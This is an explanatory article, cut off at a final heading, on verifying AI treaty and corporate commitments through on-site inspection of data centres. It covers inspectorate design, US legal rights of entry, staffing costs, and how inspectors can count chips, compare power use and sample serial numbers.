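# On-site verification of AI commitments: inspections, physical presence and their costs

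## What on-site verification of AI means

On-site verification of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether a commitment about AI is being kept by using inspectors, or instruments they have installed, at the site where it applies. The site is usually a data centre, a building that holds thousands of networked computers, or the offices of a company that develops AI models. The commitment may be a treaty between governments, a condition on an export licence or a company's public promise about safety. The host is the state or company whose site, computers or staff are inspected. The inspectorate is the body that sends the inspectors, and may be a rival state, an international organisation, a regulator or a private evaluator.

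Most of the thinking about on-site verification of AI comes from arms control. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verification as any process states can use to assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They argue that without verification, states can miss deals they would all prefer, because each has reason to fear that the others will cheat while it complies.

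### Why large-scale AI leaves a physical trace

Developers train a modern AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers that determine its output. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training takes place on AI chips (also called accelerators), which are processors designed for training and running AI models. A training run is one complete training process. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. After training, similar chips run the model to answer users' requests. The workload of a set of chips is whatever they are computing at a given moment.

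A rough calculation shows how large a site a leading training run needs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and manages 40 percent of that in practice, one chip would need almost 800 years to train such a system, and 10,000 chips would need 29 days. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site uses 15 megawatts continuously, about as much as 12,000 American homes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a doubling time of roughly six months for training compute over the past decade. At that pace, a leading run in late 2026 would be some 25 times larger than the 2024 run described here.

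A site on that scale is hard to conceal because it needs a grid connection, cooling plant, deliveries, guards, and technicians to replace failed parts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for checking hardware because developers cannot do without chips, and outsiders can detect, count and withhold them. Few firms make these chips, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Software has none of these properties. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

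The trace may become harder to detect, though. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which developers can spread one training run over many distant data centres at little cost, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. With either development, inspectors would have to visit many more buildings, which would be smaller and more ordinary.

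### The commitments, and what a visitor could see

Six kinds of commitment come up repeatedly. A cap on training size forbids training runs above some number of FLOP. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a milder version for the United States and China, which allows large runs if the developer declares them beforehand and accepts monitoring. A pause stops some kind of training altogether. A cap on chips limits how much hardware a state or company may hold, and export conditions tie particular chips to a particular place and user. Companies also promise to follow safety practices. In September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The last kind is a ban on some line of research.

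| Commitment | What a visitor could observe | What a visitor could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training size | Number and type of chips, the network between them, power use, any activity logs | How many operations went into one model, above all if several sites shared the work |
| Pause in training | Idle machines, low power use, cold cooling plant | Whether machines that still serve users also do some training |
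| Cap on chips | Serial numbers, racks, signs of tampering | Chips at a site that the host never declared |
| Export conditions | Whether the chips are at the licensed address, and who runs the building | Who uses them over a network from another country |
| Company safety practices | Tests under way, security measures, documents, the answers staff give | Whether the tests capture what the model can do; what staff leave out |
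| Ban on some research | Projects, code and experiments that the host shows, or that staff describe | Ideas, small experiments on ordinary computers, work at another office |

Inspectors can check what hardware a data centre holds more easily than what that hardware computes. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips aren't moved, provided that governments let them in. But a rack of chips looks the same whatever its workload. Wasil and colleagues list activity logs among the things an inspector would read at a data centre, but concede that without chips that keep such logs, inspections would probably not detect a forbidden training run.

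*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, while Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, though five years of serious effort might make it possible. These judgements are compatible because people can enter the building now but could establish less there than most of the proposed rules require. For AI-enabled weapons, which are mobile and secret, Harack and colleagues expect only limited verifiability even after the five years.

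The strictest version of a pause on AI training, shutting data centres down, is also the simplest to verify. David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is no expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean doing this and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is very expensive for the host, who loses every harmless use of the chips along with the forbidden one, so the main need is for methods that would let the chips keep running under monitoring.

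Full access is not enough to verify safety practices. An evaluator can watch a company test its model for dangerous abilities and still not know whether the test was any good. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that favours strict international limits on AI, calls evaluating the capacities of the leading models an unsolved problem. Numerical limits raise a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even proof that a model stayed below a set number of operations would leave open whether the limit makes anyone safer.

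### Forms of physical presence

The nuclear policy analyst Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI tend to conflate two traditions of on-site inspection that offer precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Arms control inspectors check a rival state's weapons against a negotiated limit. A regime for commercial data centres would resemble the IAEA's work, while a US-Chinese limit on military AI would belong to arms control and would have far less goodwill to draw on.

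The most familiar form is the routine visit, in which inspectors examine an agreed list of things on agreed terms. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 such inspections a year, in which inspectors counted the warheads on missiles and the nuclear weapons on bombers. Wasil and colleagues think this may be a useful precedent for data centres, because the visits were few, highly structured and mostly about counting hardware. A first visit, the baseline inspection, confirms the host's declaration and gives later inspectors something to compare with. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, and a host can do a great deal of computing between them.

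A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place where one party suspects a violation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has rules for such inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let a member state request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Short notice makes it harder for the host to remove evidence. But the accuser chooses the location, and the host will wonder whether the suspicion is real or a pretext for looking around the site.

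Inspectors at a permanent post stay on site. START I, which preceded New START, provided for continuous monitoring at specific facilities. In one form, portal monitoring, inspectors continuously watch everything that enters and leaves the site, so they can track shipments of chips but not workloads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further and require continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites, the data centres that the host has reported.

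A camera, a seal, a power meter or a monitor on the network cables can often replace a resident inspector. IAEA inspectors put uniquely identifiable seals on nuclear material and check on later visits for signs that someone has opened them. Such devices reduce the number of visits needed, but someone still has to install them, vet them and come back to see whether the host has interfered with them. For AI, Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record the traffic between chips or their power use, but many of these do not exist yet or remain untested against a determined cheat.

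The least discussed form is a rule that certain acts may take place only with an inspector present. American meat producers, for example, cannot slaughter animals unless staff of the Food Safety and Inspection Service, a government agency, are on site. An AI equivalent might forbid a developer to start a very large training run, or to open a sealed rack of chips, without a witness. Under such a rule, work stops when an inspector is absent, whereas a missed scheduled visit only leaves a gap in the record. This gives the host a strong reason to welcome inspectors, though it may well resent the inspectorate's power to halt its work.

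### Checking from a distance

Remote methods are an alternative to on-site inspection, and hosts usually prefer them. National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other intelligence, which it can use without anyone's permission. Satellites can detect the cooling equipment and waste heat of a large data centre, and customs records can show an unexplained surge in chip imports, but these methods cannot show what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore would use them to learn the broad outline of another state's activity, such as its investment in chips and power, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. Remote methods are most useful for finding sites that the host has not declared, which scheduled inspections cannot do.

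Reports from the host cost even less, but they are only as reliable as the host is honest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts them as a starting point but not as a replacement for outside oversight.

In theory, cryptographic proofs are the most attractive alternative. They let a host prove a statement about a computation without revealing anything else. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already do this without exposing a model's weights or data. But a proof that comes from a chip is only as reliable as the assurance that nobody has tampered with the chip, and it doesn't cover chips outside the scheme. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware could be secure enough for use between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of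 dollars to impossible. Until that dispute is settled, people on site can make up for some of the missing technology, which is why Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful about agreements that depend on unfinished tools.

States have tried to verify arms control without inspectors before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control for years, and that the agreements reached in the early 1970s relied on national technical means. The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban show what can be lost without inspectors. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over how many inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev offered three and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government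 could accept, rather than seismologists' estimates. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year excluded underground tests, which were the only kind that needed inspectors.

### Detecting a violation and responding to it

Wasil and colleagues distinguish verification, which detects violations, from enforcement, which responds to them. They ask only that verification very probably detect a violation, and do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Governments then decide how to respond, and they might reasonably treat a little chip smuggling more mildly than an illegal training run. An inspectorate can therefore do its job perfectly and still change nothing if governments don't act on its findings. It can also be useful without ever finding a violation, if the risk of discovery deters hosts from cheating or if inspections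 let honest hosts prove that they are complying.

Verification and enforcement overlap in places. A host who turns inspectors away has shown them nothing, but Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make the refusal a violation or let the other parties assume the worst. Some hardware that could report on a chip could also shut it down. Baker and colleagues are wary of such dual-purpose tools and propose that several parties must approve before anyone uses them to enforce a rule.

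### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty on AI has inspectors. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Researchers from both countries are working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out several approaches and concludes that arrangements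 acceptable to both sides still need research and testing. If nuclear history is a guide, politics may be a bigger obstacle than the research, since Panda holds that domestic and international politics have held back nuclear verification more than technology has.

Companies have moved faster than states. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, ideally with access close to an employee's. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's terms were much narrower than its chief executive had promised (*OpenAI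 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI invited the assessors to examine the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's stay is six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

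## Choosing who inspects and giving them a right of entry

The outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 are there at the companies' invitation. A treaty or law can't depend on invitations, so its drafters have to decide who sends the inspectors and give those inspectors a legal right to enter buildings that mostly belong to private firms.

### Who could do the inspecting

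In the most common arrangement, rival states inspect each other. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* The main advantage of this arrangement is that each government trusts its own inspectors. But the number of inspection teams grows quickly as more states join. Two states need two teams, one in each direction, while 20 states that all inspect one another need 380.

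A new international body would replace all those teams with a single staff, and an accused state would find it harder to dismiss the findings as politically motivated. But governments would have to agree on the body's powers, budget and leadership before it could inspect anything. The nuclear equivalent took decades to establish, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Handing the job to an existing organisation, such as the IAEA, might save some of that time, though Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against this approach. The IAEA's inspectors specialise in nuclear materials, so it would still have to recruit AI specialists.

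Within a single country, a regulator is the natural choice because it can get a warrant and penalise a firm that obstructs it. But a foreign rival has little reason to trust the regulator's findings. A regulator may also be short of staff, in which case hired auditors could carry out some inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that either the US export control agency or accredited auditors could inspect data centres with restricted chips, depending on the risk and the company's record. The auditors would need secure access to the government's export records to verify a list of serial numbers.

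An auditor's certificate can also cover less than its readers suppose. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would limit each finding to one defined AI service under specified conditions, since the risk changes with the configuration and the setting. A good result would not extend to the developer or to a whole family of models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for audits, with short-notice inspections of buildings and destructive testing of sample chips at the top. Brundage and colleagues consider that level out of reach for now, for both technical and organisational reasons.

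### What states have chosen before

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied which inspectors past treaties used. Their study came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and draws on a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted inspectors into three types: the parties themselves, an organisation that the treaty created, and an existing organisation that the parties delegated the work to.

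Bilateral treaties used mutual inspection 95 percent of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs a purpose-built inspectorate.

The tenfold gap overstates the case. More than half of the multilateral cases had no institutional inspectors. The percentages also seem to count mechanisms rather than treaties (no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer gives 4.9 percent), so treaties with many provisions count for more. The database records what states agreed to, which may differ from what would have detected cheating. A deal between the United States and China alone would be bilateral, and for such deals the record favours mutual inspection.

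Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties did. This finding lies behind the three-layer regime that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for AI:

- A global monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and whatever readings hosts volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly, at a member state's request, or routinely if the site was among the most important.
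- Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

They want the automatic trigger because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. But the trigger depends on reliable data, and a host that plans to cheat can withhold voluntary readings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also leave open how to set the threshold for an alarm.

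### A draft treaty and a proposed agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described an inspectorate in some detail in its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any state could join, but an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern. The council would act by consensus, pay for the regular budget and appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The Director-General would run a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

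The draft combines an international secretariat with the older practice of rivals monitoring each other. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors who were physically present at the site. Anything larger would be illegal, with a few exceptions for uses such as medicine.

MIRI's proposal would require states to declare and open to monitoring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI chose this number because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of an unmonitored set could not practically carry out a forbidden run. Few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would escape the rules. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, gather them into declared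 sites and register them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The technical body could tell a state to move its chips into fewer sites if they were too spread out to monitor.

The council's veto is the weak point. The council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so as written, the rules could let either power block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI could reply that neither country would sign without a veto, and that inspectors would still be present at the declared sites. Other members would have to accept inspection without having a vote on the council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a similar objection to controls on AI hardware generally, warning of a verification system that poorer countries can use but cannot govern.

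*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a proposal by Robinson (2025) for an international AI agency. The United Nations would convene the agency, and the United States and China would negotiate a first version by 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes building the agency gradually from the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The institutes would first evaluate leading models, then develop shared safeguards and monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come only in the fifth and last phase. Like the IAEA, the agency would both spread the benefits of the technology and police it.

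| | MIRI's draft treaty | Agency built from the safety institutes |
|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | Allied states with AI safety institutes |
| Inspectors | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body to coordinate | National regulators at home; agency inspections later |
| What it covers | Clusters above 16 H100s; training above 10^24 FLOP banned | Training runs above about 10^26 FLOP, allowed under scrutiny |
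| Reason to join | Members may keep and run AI chips | Only states with certified regulation may import advanced chips |
| Pace | Sites declared within 120 days | Years or decades |

The gradual route requires much less of governments at the start, but it would begin among allies, who have the least need to inspect one another.

### The right of entry in American law

A government that signs a treaty still has to get inspectors into buildings it does not own. In the United States, the obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The leading case on business inspections is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, asked to search the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. OSHA's selection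 process had picked the firm, and nobody had complained about it. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, asked to see a warrant and turned the inspector away when he had none. The Court ruled in Barlow's favor.

The warrant that the Court required is fairly easy to get. The agency has to show that the inspection meets reasonable legislative or administrative standards, but doesn't need cause to believe that the firm has broken a rule. A judge can issue this administrative warrant without hearing the owner, which lets the inspector come back unannounced. The Court was unconvinced by the government's argument that an owner could hide small violations between refusing entry and the inspector's return. The worry is more serious for data centres, where an operator could stop a training job and delete the logs in minutes, so an AI inspectorate would do better to get the warrant before the first visit.

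Inspectors may need no warrant in a closely regulated industry, where anyone who enters the trade knows to expect government supervision. This exception is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, the U.S. Supreme Court majority counted only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015), a note by the law firm Proskauer, lists three conditions for warrantless inspections in these industries. The regulatory scheme must serve a substantial government interest, the inspections must be necessary to further the scheme, and the statute must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant.

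AI developers would be hard to fit into this exception today, since the United States has no federal programme of regular inspections for them. The industry's newness would not necessarily exclude it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is, whatever its age. The majority in *Patel* also stressed that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, and it would be harder to argue the same of the most powerful AI models. Congress could probably bring AI within the exception, but it would have to regulate the industry heavily first.

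For records such as logs of chip activity, *Patel* allows a lighter tool, the administrative subpoena. An agency can issue this written demand without a judge's approval, as long as the company can ask a neutral decision-maker to review it before facing any penalty. Officers who reasonably suspect tampering may guard the records until the review hearing. At a data centre, that might mean sealing the servers that hold the logs.

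### Admitting foreign inspectors

In 1998, Congress passed a law to let foreign inspectors into private American plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the U.S. Code, a government office must give the plant written notice of a routine inspection, if possible within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. The notice explains why the OPCW selected the plant and names the inspectors. An FBI agent accompanies the team. Staff of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency may not join it, presumably so that an owner who admits the inspectors does not risk a fine for unrelated violations.

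The government first asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. It can then apply for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. But for a challenge inspection, the U.S. Code requires a criminal search warrant, with probable cause to believe that someone has violated the law. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

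Legislators could copy much of this for data centres, but some of its limits would severely weaken an AI inspectorate. Except at plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals, a judge can't issue a routine warrant if the site has already had more than one routine inspection that year. For the least sensitive categories, the national total may not exceed 20 a year. Inspectors may not see research data, which at an AI company includes the training code, unless the convention requires it. The President may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If China reserved the same right, American inspectors could lose access to the sites that most concerned the US government.

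### Who the inspectors answer to

Inspectors who get in may still not report honestly. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with 473 of these plants. They left about half under the usual system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

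Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 percent of plants as breaking the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent were. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The better auditing also led the plants to cut their pollution.

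The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them had the most effect. A chimney reading is also easy to repeat, whereas a second team may be unable to reconstruct what a data centre was computing last month. Even so, an AI company that picks and pays its own assessor reproduces the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A cheap remedy would be for companies to pay into a fund and for somebody else to choose the assessor.

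Government inspectors can have independence problems too. The US government's testing centre for AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. There they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

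A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress had begun asking why. Critics fear that the government could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both may be right, but for an inspectorate the missing reports are the bigger problem, because outsiders can't tell whether it has found nothing or is withholding its findings. A legal duty to publish would help, as would a director whom politicians can't easily dismiss. MIRI's draft gives its Director-General a fixed term but also lets the council recall them.

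### How many inspectors, and at what pay

A rough calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Assume that an inspectorate covers 200 sites, visits each four times a year, and sends five inspectors for five days each time:

200 sites × 4 visits × 5 inspectors × 5 days = 20,000 inspector-days a year

If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, and the rest on travel, reports and training, the inspectorate needs 200 inspectors, about twice the OPCW's 100 or so. The IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, a little over two per facility. The 800 visits assumed here would therefore be a smaller but more intensive programme.

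The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Monthly visits to 200 sites would take 600 inspectors, and a resident team at each site as large as the one at Votkinsk would take 6,000. The count of 200 sites also depends on states having gathered their chips into a few large buildings. Until they did, MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would cover a great many small clusters.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine learning engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Salaries for 200 inspectors would cost $16 million to $26 million a year at IAEA and OPCW rates, and at least $100 million at the engineers' rates. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

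These sums are small compared with the value of the chips the inspectors would be checking. At MIRI's 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, a single site with 10,000 of them holds more than $300 million worth of chips. Not every inspector has to be a machine learning engineer, since reading serial numbers and checking seals takes care but not research experience. If 40 of the 200 inspectors were specialists earning $500,000 and the others earned $105,000, salaries would total about $37 million. Governments could afford that, though they may find it awkward to pay a specialist several times as much as the head of the agency.

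Keeping the staff might be harder than hiring them. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a brain drain. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 200 would have to replace at least 29 people a year. AI specialists might leave sooner, often for the companies they inspected. An inspector who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient. Banning these moves for a year or two would reduce the temptation but also make the post less attractive.

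Inspectors would also need frequent retraining, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures that chemical weapons inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work. If retraining cut each inspector's time in the field from 100 days to 80, the same programme of visits would need 250 inspectors instead of 200.

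## Counting and guarding the chips at a declared data centre

Inspectors with the right to enter a declared data centre begin with a baseline inspection to check the host's declaration. The model comes from Cold War missile treaties. When Soviet teams first visited American missile sites in the summer of 1988, an American officer described the job as "basically to count and record", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*.

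Take a hypothetical site with a power supply of 100 megawatts. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment, the site can run 50,000 chips:

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 50,000 chips

### The declaration

The host's declaration would list the type, serial number and rack position of every chip, and include a floor plan and the capacity of the power supply and cooling plant. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes adding the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort the inspectors. The host would send all this before the visit so that the inspectors know what they should find.

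The first declarations may be hard to compile. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips are already in use and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. The US government has export filings, but these show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, which may differ from the number in a particular building today. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, American record-keeping rules require inventory logs only from a special class of pre-approved data centres, which report twice a year.

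### The walk-through and the power comparison

On arrival, the inspectors walk through the building with the floor plan, look into every room and count the racks. If each rack holds 50 chips, the site has 1,000 racks, which a few people could count in a morning. Nobody should move hardware during the count, or the host could carry servers from a room the inspectors have counted to one they haven't. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the IAEA sometimes goes further and has a nuclear plant shut down a process line while inspectors recount the material.

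The inspectors then work out how much electricity the declared chips should use and compare this with the meters. If the site uses much more than expected, it may have chips the host hasn't declared. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting, and warn that it is difficult at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers. The type of chip makes a large difference. By their figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so 100 megawatts could run about 77,000.

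Even with only one type of chip, the comparison is coarse. An error of 5 percent is 5 megawatts, enough to run 2,500 chips. Whether that matters depends on the limit the inspectors are checking. At MIRI's estimated speed for an H100, 2,500 of these chips would take less than five days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, but about 15 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A host could also leave some declared chips idle and use their electricity to run hidden ones, which would keep the site's total power use normal. Meters on individual racks would show which chips were idle, though inspectors would have to protect the meters from tampering.

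### How many chips to check

A count of racks doesn't show that the right chips are inside them. For that, inspectors have to read serial numbers, which would take far too long for all 50,000 chips. They can check a random sample instead, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. The formula used in nuclear safeguards is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

- N is the number of chips on the declared list.
- d is the number of those chips that are missing, or that the host has replaced with fakes.
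- β (beta) is the risk that inspectors will accept of finding none of the d chips.
- n is the number of chips they have to check.

If inspectors check n of N chips at random, the probability that any one missing chip is outside the sample is 1 − n/N. The probability that all d missing chips are outside it is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The formula is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr of the IAEA note in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, but the error is very small at a site this large.

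Suppose the inspectors want a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 500 missing chips. Then β is 0.05, and 0.05^(1/500) is about 0.994, so they have to check about 300 chips:

n = 50,000 × (1 − 0.99403) ≈ 300

| Missing chips out of 50,000 | Chips to check for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30 |
| 500 | 300 |
| 50 | 2,900 |
| 16 | 8,500 |
| 1 | 47,500 |

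If three pairs of inspectors work eight hours a day and each pair spends five minutes on a chip, 300 chips take about a day and 2,900 take ten days.

Random checks are therefore good at catching large-scale cheating and poor at catching a few missing chips. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) finds the same for audits of data. If auditors check each item with a probability of 10 percent, they will almost certainly catch at least one of 50 bad items, but they have only a 10 percent chance of catching a single bad item. These odds assume that the host cannot predict the sample and that a failure to produce a selected item counts against the host. Without the second condition, a host could say that every missing chip was away for repair.

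The inspectorate has to decide how small a loss it needs to catch. The IAEA bases this threshold on weapons. According to Krieger and Burr, it sets d at the number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Chips have no agreed equivalent. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would be very strict, since inspectors would have to check a sixth of the site. At MIRI's rate, 500 missing chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, and 50 could do so in about eight months.

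Repeat visits improve the odds only gradually. An inspection that samples 300 chips has a 26 percent chance of detecting that 50 are missing. Inspectors who come every three months visit twice in the eight months that those 50 chips need, which raises the chance to 45 percent.

### Extra chips and hidden rooms

Sampling from the declared list can't reveal chips that the host left off it, however large the sample, because inspectors pick serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips.

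To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to start from the racks. They choose rack positions at random, read the serial number of whatever is there and look for it in the declaration. Financial auditors check warehouse stock both from the records to the shelves and from the shelves to the records for the same reason. The formula still applies, with N as the number of rack positions and d as the number that hold unlisted chips.

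This works only in rooms that the inspectors know about. A hidden room for 2,500 chips would need about 50 racks, which fit in a space smaller than a tennis court. But it would also need 5 megawatts of electricity and enough cooling to remove that much heat. Inspectors can follow power cables, pipes and network cables to see where they end, and measure the building inside and out to look for missing space. If the host is allowed to shroud sensitive equipment, inspectors will also need a way to rule out chips under the covers.

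Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so an inspectorate could compare those plants' shipping records with what hosts declared. This check wouldn't require access to the data centre.

### Swapped hardware

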